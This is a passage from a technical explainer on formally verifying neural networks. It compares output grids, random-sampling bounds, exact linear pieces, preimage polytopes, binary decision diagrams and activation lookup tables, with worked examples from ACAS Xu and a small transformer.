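To find a proof that needs less computation, Gross and colleagues worked out how the models do the task. A transformer computes its answer from a weighted average of the tokens it reads, which here are the four numbers. In these models, a number's weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1. The largest number therefore dominates the average, and the model copies it to the output.

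Their faster proof runs the model only on sequences that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. For the sequence 12, 50, 7, 31, it includes sequences such as 50, 12, 12, 31 and 7, 50, 7, 31, but none with both 12 and 7. Because the model averages, a correct answer on all the simpler sequences implies a correct answer on the original. If the model fails on any of them, the proof counts its answer on the original as wrong, even though that answer may be right. The proof also assumes the least favourable order of the numbers. It takes about 2²⁵ operations and guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.953.

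Shorter proofs exist, but they guarantee less. One type bounds parts of the model separately, without checking even the three-number combinations. It takes about 2²¹ operations and guarantees 0.70. Like the interval bounds in the earlier two-unit example, separate bounds are loose because they combine maxima that can occur at different inputs. Gross and colleagues tighten the bounds by moving the average effect of one part into the other before taking the worst case. Without this step, the guarantee falls to 0.35.

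The advantage over exhaustive checking grows with the length of the sequence:

| Numbers in the sequence | Possible sequences | Operations to run them all | Operations for the three-number proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 94.1% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 91.4% | 99.9% |
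| 20 | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 88.4% | 99.5% |

The actual accuracies for more than four numbers are estimates from samples. The proof for 20 numbers ran in under two minutes. But with a guaranteed accuracy of 88.4%, the model might still be wrong on up to 11.6% of sequences, so this kind of proof can't replace a table when a rule must hold for every input.

### Do such proofs scale?

Larger models are much harder to verify. Even in the small transformer, replacing four matrices with simple approximations and assuming their errors combine in the worst way produced a useless guarantee, although the actual error was small. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general scheme as a program that takes the weights and an explanation of the model and returns a guaranteed level of performance. A better explanation allows a tighter guarantee for the same amount of computation. According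 to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a 2025 paper by Wu and others, unrelated to the work on image classifiers, confirmed this for networks trained on group operations, which generalise arithmetic.

Writing each proof by hand is a bottleneck, and *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines a way to automate it. A crosscoder is a second network trained to describe the activity in all layers of the original network as a combination of a few features. The proof bounds the description's error layer by layer. If the error before a layer is at most e and the layer has Lipschitz constant K, the error after it is at most K·e plus any new error the description adds at that layer. With K = 2 at every layer, the bound on an early error grows about a thousandfold over ten layers.

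The paper tests this on language models, mainly one with 33 million parameters that writes short stories. The method treats each unit as if only its strongest feature mattered and counts the rest as error. In ordinary crosscoders, that feature accounts for 30% of the total on average. Penalising the other features during training raises the share to 80% but also increases the crosscoder's own error by about 20%. The method then gives meaningful bounds for a single layer, but not for the whole model.

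The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, also studies estimates that come without proof. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) calculates a network's average output from its weights, without running the network, by passing an approximate probability distribution through the layers. For networks with 256 inputs and four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of random sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), contains the algorithms and the proofs of how their error scales. So far the advantage holds only for untrained networks with random weights.

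This kind of analysis can fail even on tiny trained networks. ARC's *AlgZoo*, also from 2026, collects small models trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC's researchers more or less fully understand a 32-parameter model that takes three numbers, but not a 432-parameter model that takes ten. They would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate the larger model's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by sampling.

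### Using fewer or coarser inputs

An engineer who controls the design can often remove inputs before building the table. Two aircraft in a horizontal plane are described by eight numbers, since each has two coordinates, a heading and a speed. ACAS Xu needs only five, because the right advisory doesn't depend on where the encounter takes place or which way is north. At 41 values per input, three more inputs would have made the table 68,921 times as large. However, splitting the system into separate networks doesn't reduce the total number of grid points, which is still about 30 million across the 35 networks in Jia and Rinard's version.

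Inputs that matter less can have fewer grid values. The earlier error limit adds up Lᵢhᵢ/2 over the inputs, so a small Lᵢ allows a large hᵢ. Suppose ten inputs range from 0 to 1. The output changes by at most 10 per unit for two of them, 1 for three and 0.1 for the other five:

| Grid values per input | Grid points | Largest rounding error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 for every input | About 10¹⁷ | 0.235 |
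| 50, 5 and 1, in order of importance | 312,500 | 0.75 |

The five least important inputs then stay fixed at 0.5. Krieg and Ullrich describe a similar result for smooth functions: the number of runs needed for a small average error grows only polynomially with d if the influence of later inputs falls off fast enough. The engineer has to derive a network's constants Lᵢ from its weights, because estimates from samples can be too low.

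Coarsening an image loses much more information. If a system shrinks each picture to 5 × 5 black or white pixels before passing it to the network, there are 2²⁵ possible inputs, and running the network on all of them takes about half a minute. With 7 × 7 pixels, it would take nearly 18 years. The table is exact for the whole system in either case, but 25 black or white pixels preserve very little of a photograph.

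Sometimes a network's structure reduces the number of points needed. Krieg and Ullrich list several classes of functions that avoid the curse of dimensionality, including sums of functions that each depend on only a few inputs. A network that adds up one small subnetwork for each pair of ten inputs needs 45 tables of 2,500 points, or 112,500 points in total. Properties are still harder to check than outputs are to look up. Adding the largest entries of all 45 tables gives a safe upper limit on the output, but it may be far too high, as with interval bounds.

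Another example is a network that reduces 784 pixels to two weighted sums and computes its output from them. With 50 values for each sum, a table has 2,500 points, and it is exact if the system rounds the sums to those values. To check a property for a set of pictures, the engineer needs to know which pairs of sums those pictures can produce. If each pixel varies independently within a fixed range, the engineer can find these pairs by linear programming. If a deep network computes the two numbers instead, finding the possible pairs is a verification problem with 784 inputs.

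### Using relationships between inputs

Inputs often depend on each other, so most combinations on the grid never occur. For example, ten temperature sensors along a pipe might each report one of 50 whole-degree values, with neighbouring readings never differing by more than one degree. The first sensor then has 50 possible values, and each of the others has at most three, given the reading before it. That makes at most 50 × 3⁹ = 984,150 combinations, compared with about 10¹⁷ on the full grid.

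The number of grid points still grows exponentially, but with a base of 3 instead of 50. The guarantee also holds only while the relationship between the inputs does. A broken sensor can produce a combination that isn't in the table, so the controller's response to it hasn't been checked. The system therefore has to detect such readings and switch to a fallback.

This works for the pipe because a simple rule describes which readings can occur. Photographs also fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, but nobody has an exact rule for which part, so an engineer can't list the grid points that matter.

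### Tables around one input

A table can also cover a small neighbourhood of one input instead of the whole space, as Wu and colleagues do for image classifiers. In one of their examples, a small change, of Euclidean length 0.88, switches the network's reading of a sign from "go right or straight" to "go left or straight".

Making the neighbourhood small doesn't reduce the number of dimensions. If each of 784 pixels may stay the same or move one step up or down, there are 3⁷⁸⁴, or about 10³⁷⁴, variations of a single picture. Limiting how many pixels may change helps more:

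| Pixels that may change | Variations of one picture | Time at a million runs a second |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 1.2 million | 1.2 seconds |
| Up to 3 | 641 million | 11 minutes |
| Up to 10 | About 2 × 10²⁵ | Hundreds of billions of years |

The table for two pixels proves nothing about a faint change to the whole picture, such as a shadow.

Wu and colleagues search the larger neighbourhoods without listing every point. Each closer misclassified picture they find lowers the upper limit on the maximum safe radius, while a separate search outwards from the original picture raises the lower limit. They can stop at any time and have valid limits for the grid, but on large images these limits may still be far apart.

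An engineer who cares about particular changes to a picture can tabulate only those changes. Let u be a pattern that brightens a picture x₀ and v one that adds haze. The pictures x₀ + a·u + b·v depend on just two numbers, a and b, so trying 50 values of each takes 2,500 runs. Repeating this for 10,000 pictures takes 25 seconds. The margin condition can then cover the values between grid points, using a Lipschitz constant with respect to a and b. Pictures outside these 10,000 two-dimensional slices remain unchecked.

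### Random sampling

Random sampling avoids the exponential growth because it solves an easier problem. It can estimate an average with far fewer runs. With L = 10, the outputs span a range of at most 10, so the average of 2,500 random runs has a typical error of at most 0.1, regardless of the number of inputs. A guarantee from fixed points took 46 values per input, or about 4 × 10¹⁶ runs for ten inputs.

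Krieg and Ullrich report that randomness often fails to remove the curse of dimensionality when accuracy is required at every input, even for the very smooth functions of Novak and Woźniakowski. A network can also have a small average error but large errors at some inputs. In an example from Berner and colleagues, a network with a single input variable learned a wavy function from 1,000 samples with an average error of 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, almost 70 times as much.

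Random sampling can put an upper bound on the share of inputs that violate a property. Suppose an engineer draws 860,672 inputs uniformly at random, as many as there are points in Jia and Rinard's grid, and every one passes. If a share p of the input space failed, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)⁸⁶⁰⁶⁷². That chance is 5% when p is about 3.5 in a million, and smaller for any larger p. The engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 3.5 inputs in a million fail. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the calculation, so the bound is the same for two dimensions as for 784. Three billion samples, which would take 50 minutes at a million a second, would lower the bound to one in a billion if they all passed.

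The points of a regular grid don't support this statement, because they aren't random and can all miss a narrow failing region.

The bound does not prove that the property holds, because 3.5 in a million of all 28 × 28 pictures is still more than 10¹⁸⁸² pictures. At that rate, a controller that runs once a second on inputs distributed like the samples could fail about once every 80 hours. There is also a 5% risk of accepting a network whose failing share is exactly at the limit.

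With many inputs, a tiny share of the space can also be surprisingly wide. Suppose the failing inputs form a cube with a volume of 3.5 millionths of the whole:

| Inputs | Length of each side, as a share of the input's range |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 10 | 28% |
| 784 | 98% |

A sampling bound and the margin condition therefore work together only when there are few input dimensions. In the two-dimensional example from Mulagaleti and Del Prete, only a small share of states failed, so every state away from the edges was close to one that passed. With 784 input dimensions, the centre of the failing cube is almost half the full range away from the nearest passing input in the maximum norm.

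The result also applies only to the distribution from which the samples came. Uniformly random pictures look like television static, so a million successes on them are little evidence of how the network handles photographs. Drawing from recorded photographs makes the test more relevant, but the bound covers only situations like those in the recordings, which may not include the rarest ones. ARC calls sampling essentially useless for events much less likely than one in N, where N is the number of samples. Its own method sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times lower than one in N to within 30%, using about as much computation as N samples take, but again only for networks with random weights.

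## What can be precomputed instead of a grid of outputs?

An engineer can compute something once from the network's weights and reuse it for many queries, instead of running the network on a grid. The lower bounds on the number of runs don't apply to this approach, just as they didn't apply to the structure-based proofs for the small transformer. Some of the results cover every input, but each method has its own size limit.

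### Exact linear pieces

A ReLU network is linear wherever no unit switches on or off, so its input space divides into pieces with flat sides, and an engineer can store the boundaries and the formula of each piece. The network from the first section, whose spike the whole-number grid missed, has three kinks and so four pieces:

| Piece | Output | At the left end | At the right end |
|---|---|---|---|
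| 0 to 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 1000x − 400 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 600 − 1000x | 100 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On each piece, the output is largest at one of the ends. You can therefore tell whether the output exceeds a given limit anywhere in the range by checking the five points 0, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 10, which was not possible with the grid's eleven points.

For a deeper network, we split the pieces layer by layer. Suppose a second layer computes max(0, f(x) − 50). The first layer's output, f(x), crosses 50 at x = 0.45 and x = 0.55, so two of the four pieces split, making six. One unit in a later layer can add several kinks, so the number of pieces can grow quickly with depth.

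The count also depends on how a piece is defined. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identifies six definitions in use. The two-layer example has six pieces if every combination of active units counts separately, four if neighbours with the same formula merge, and three if the two separate stretches with output zero also count as one. The finest division is convenient for verification because all its pieces are convex.

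### Slices of a larger input space

*SyReNN* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) computes a network's exact linear pieces on two-dimensional slices of the input space. The program starts with one polygon and goes through the network layer by layer. Because the earlier layers are linear on each polygon, the boundary where a unit switches is a straight line. The program evaluates the unit at the polygon's corners and, if some values are positive and others negative, cuts the polygon along that line.

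As with interpolation, testing the corners of each piece is enough to determine whether "strong left" always wins, but not whether the winner is always either "strong left" or "strong right". Solving a small linear program for each of the other advisories checks the second rule exactly.

For ACAS Xu, Sotoudeh and Thakur fixed the intruder's heading and both speeds and let its position vary. Each of eight such slices had between 30,769 and 38,965 pieces and took 10 to 13 seconds to compute. The bounding tool DeepPoly took 128 to 153 seconds with 10,000 boxes per slice, and its decision boundaries were still imprecise. The exact maps also show pockets of strong turns inside areas where the network otherwise advises weak ones.

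The network can have many inputs, as long as the slice has only one or two dimensions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) introduced the method for straight lines. Computing the exact pieces along 100 lines took 21, 183 and 616 seconds on three image classifiers of increasing size. Exact pieces could also close the gaps in the brightness and haze slices described earlier, without a Lipschitz constant. But in higher dimensions the program must track how the corners, edges and faces of each piece fit together, and Sotoudeh and Thakur found that this took too much computation.

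In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) avoid much of that bookkeeping. Their program starts in one piece, crosses each face to find the neighbours, and uses a small linear program to confirm that each neighbour exists. The next layer then divides each piece independently of the others, so many processors can share the work. They report that the program lists the pieces more than 150 times faster than competing tools.

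They use it to check certificates for control systems. A certificate here must be zero at the point where the system comes to rest and positive everywhere else. With exact pieces, it is enough to check this at the corners, even near the rest point, where the margin test fails. To prove that the certificate falls over time, the program bounds the system's motion within each piece. This proof leaves out a box around the rest point that extends a millionth of a unit in each direction.

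Yarbrough and colleagues prove that the search finds every piece, but the program discards any piece too thin to contain a ball of a certain minimum radius, and the proof doesn't account for this. Sotoudeh and Thakur also use floating-point arithmetic, and suggest confirming the results with more precise numbers where exactness matters.

### How many pieces are there?

A network with two inputs and one hidden layer of n units has at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces, or 1,276 for 50 units. With five inputs, the limit for 50 units is about 2.4 million, and doubling the units multiplies it by about 33. For any fixed number of inputs, the limit grows polynomially with the number of units. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* uses this to show that the time to verify a network with one hidden layer is also polynomial in the number of units. The algorithm lists the pieces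 and solves a linear program on each one for every output condition.

Deep networks can have exponentially many pieces for their size, but they usually don't. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves a much lower limit on the average number in networks with random weights, one that grows like nᵈ/d! for n units and d inputs. In the paper's experiments, the number also stays low during training.

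For the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network, that expression gives 45,000 pieces with two inputs, which is close to the numbers measured on the slices, and about 20 billion with all five. Five scores need 30 coefficients per piece, or 120 bytes, so the formulas alone would take about 2.4 terabytes, compared with 17 megabytes for Jia and Rinard's table. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that a full list of pieces is impractical for ACAS Xu.

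The length of the list is also hard to find in advance. Stargalla and colleagues show that counting the pieces exactly is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, which makes it at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. With two hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one piece is NP-hard. These results allow the number of inputs to grow, so they don't contradict the polynomial limit for a fixed number of inputs.

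### Storing the inputs that lead to an output

An engineer who cares about one particular output can store the set of inputs that produce it, called the preimage. The exact preimage consists of parts of linear pieces, so it can be just as hard to compute as the pieces themselves. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead computes one set inside the preimage and another that contains it. Each set is made up of non-overlapping polytopes (shapes with flat sides).

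The small network with u = max(0, 4x₁ − x₂), v = max(0, x₂ − x₁) and y = u + 2v shows how this works. Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1 and we want to know where y is at least 2. Since u is at least 4x₁ − x₂ and v is never negative, y is at least 2 wherever 4x₁ − x₂ ≥ 2. These inputs fill 37.5% of the input square and 90% of the true preimage.

The earlier upper limit, y ≤ 2.2x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 1.8, gives the outer set. An input can reach y = 2 only if 2.2x₁ + 0.2x₂ ≥ 0.2, which is true for 95% of the square. If we cut the square at x₁ = 0.5 and compute new limits for each half, the outer set shrinks to 75%. Zhang and colleagues repeat such cuts where they expect the greatest improvement, and adjust the slopes of the limits to make the inner set larger or the outer set smaller.

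Both sets can be used to answer later queries. If a region lies entirely inside the inner set for "clear of conflict", the network outputs "clear of conflict" throughout the region. If a region doesn't touch the outer set, the network never gives that advisory there. Because the polytopes in the inner set don't overlap, their volumes can also be added to find a guaranteed minimum share of inputs with that output. Both sets must be recomputed for a different set of outputs.

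On nine VerticalCAS networks, an exact method needed an average of 131 polytopes and 6,363 seconds. The inner set from Zhang and colleagues took 15 polytopes and 10.8 seconds, and covered 90.8% of the preimage. Each of these networks has only 21 hidden units, and three of its four inputs varied. The method also works on some larger problems:

| Problem | Polytopes in the inner set | Share of the preimage covered | Seconds |
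|---|---|---|---|
| Controller with two layers of 256 units, widest input range tested | 677 | 75.0% | 590 |
| Handwritten digit, every pixel may change by up to 0.09 | 563 | 75.1% | 366 |
| Digit, any change to a central patch of 4 × 4 pixels | 678 | 42.7% | 514 |
| Digit, any change to a corner patch of 8 × 7 pixels | 954 | 21.4% | 677 |

The program stops when it reaches its target, 75% for these problems, so it succeeded in the first two rows. In the last two, it ran out of steps first. When a patch's pixels can take any value, many more units can switch on or off, which makes the linear limits looser.

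The polytopes are proven to lie inside the preimage, but the share of it they cover is estimated from random samples. In one test, every pixel of a digit could change by up to 0.04. The verifier α,β-CROWN could not determine whether the network always recognised the digit. Two polytopes, computed in three seconds, covered every sampled input, but a random sample cannot prove that the network is always right.

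### Decision diagrams for binary networks

If every input and every unit's output is 0 or 1, the network is a logical formula, and a program can sometimes compress its complete table into a small diagram. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a unit that outputs 1 when

1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52.

If C is 0, the unit needs A or B to be 1. If C is 1, it needs both. A binary decision diagram asks about one input at a time and merges questions that lead to the same results:

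| Question | If the answer is 0 | If the answer is 1 | Combinations that give output 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C? | Go to "A, when C = 0" | Go to "A, when C = 1" | 3 + 1 = 4 of 8 |
| A, when C = 0? | Go to B | Output 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 of 4 |
| A, when C = 1? | Output 0 | Go to B | 0 + 1 = 1 of 4 |
| B? | Output 0 | Output 1 | 1 of 2 |

Without merging, the diagram would have seven questions instead of four. The last column shows how to count the inputs that give a certain output. The program starts at the bottom and adds the counts from each question's two branches, so it visits each question only once, however many inputs the diagram represents. It can similarly find how many bits of an input one has to flip to change a particular decision.

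To handle a whole network, Shi and colleagues turn each unit into a small logical circuit, connect the circuits, and compile the result into a sentential decision diagram. This more general diagram can branch on a combination of inputs instead of just one. *SDDs are Exponentially More Succinct than OBDDs* (2016) proves that it is exponentially smaller than an ordinary diagram for some functions.

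One of their networks distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones in black-and-white pictures of 16 × 16 pixels, with 98.74% accuracy. A complete table would have 2²⁵⁶ entries, or about 10⁷⁷, but the diagram has 5,900 nodes and represents the network exactly for every possible picture. For one image of a zero, the diagram shows that three white pixels are enough to make the network classify it as a zero, whatever the other 253 pixels are. Shi and colleagues used this to draw pictures that look like a one but that the network classifies as a zero.

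They also compared two networks that distinguish ones from twos with similar accuracies, 98.18% and 96.93%. Flipping the first network's decision takes an average of 11.77 pixel changes over all possible pictures, while flipping the second's takes only 3.62. On the test images, which are more relevant in practice, the averages are 4.47 and 2.61. Computing the average over all pictures requires a series of further diagrams, which can grow exponentially even if the first is small.

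Compiling even a single unit into a decision diagram is NP-hard. If the weights are whole numbers, a program can merge all partial inputs with the same running total, so the diagram's size is at most proportional to the number of inputs times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Decimal weights have to be scaled up to whole numbers first, and each extra digit makes the scaled weights ten times as large. For single units with 256 inputs that distinguish zeros from ones, two digits were enough for 98.6% accuracy, but with five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) explores other ways to build diagrams for single units, also for verification.

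These networks are much simpler than those for ACAS Xu, which have continuous inputs and ReLU units. Boniol and colleagues use decision diagrams to compress ACAS Xu's lookup tables, not its networks.

### Tables for operations inside the network

A table can also replace a single operation inside the network. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), takes one number, so its table is the same size whether the network has five inputs or 784, and all the units can share it. Sena, Song and colleagues (2021) use such tables in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* because curved functions slow down the logic solvers they use for verification.

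They give a formula for the number of entries. For a function with a slope of at most λ on a range of width W, an error of at most ε needs

N ≥ 1 + W·λ/ε.

The sigmoid's steepest slope is 0.25, and the function is almost constant below −20 and above 20. With W = 40 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 1,001 entries. The formula allows for inputs a whole spacing away from the entry used, so 501 entries are enough if the program always uses the nearest one.

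An error of 0.01 in each unit can grow in later layers. If the absolute weights into the next unit add up to 20, that unit's weighted sum can be wrong by as much as 0.2. The error doesn't matter if the deployed program uses the same table, because the solver then analyses the function that the system runs.

The table alone isn't enough to answer queries about the network, and the solver has to run again for every property. Sena and colleagues report that this and other simplifications let them verify networks with hundreds of units in less than an hour.

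A complete table for an operation on two 64-bit numbers would need 2¹²⁸ entries, one for each possible input. *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) splits such tables into small ones when the operation allows it. For example, a complete table for the ReLU of a 16-bit number has 65,536 entries, but a few tables with 256 entries each are enough. The first bit gives the sign. If the number is negative, its upper and lower eight bits both become zero. If it is positive, they stay the same, and the output is 256 times the upper eight bits plus the lower eight. For 1,000, the two halves are 3 and 232, and 3 × 256 + 232 = 1,000.

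Benno and colleagues use these tables to prove that somebody ran a network correctly on a particular input. A customer could check such a proof without repeating the computation or seeing the weights. On a laptop, a proof took 14 seconds for a language model with about 250,000 parameters and 38 seconds for GPT-2, which has 125 million. But if a network gives a dangerous advisory, the proof confirms only that the advisory came from that network. It does not show that the network satisfies a safety property, even on that input.

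To shrink some tables further, the system divides the inputs to certain activation functions by four. This changes the network's outputs slightly, so a property verified for the original network may not hold for the network in the proof.

| Method | What it stores | Which inputs it covers | Work for each query | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output grid | Outputs at the grid points | All, if the system rounds its inputs | Reading entries | Number of inputs |
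| Linear pieces | Boundaries and a formula for each piece | All inputs in the chosen space or slice | Testing corners or solving small linear programs | Number of pieces |
| Preimages | Polytopes for one set of outputs | All except those between the inner and outer sets | Comparing a region with the polytopes | Number of units that can switch |
| Decision diagrams | Merged questions about binary inputs | All binary inputs | Often one pass through the diagram | Memory during compilation |
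| Activation tables | Values of one function | All inputs in the region, through the solver | A new solver run | Solver time |
| Split tables in Jolt Atlas | Parts of an operation's table | One input per proof | A new proof of one run | Proves correct execution, not safety |
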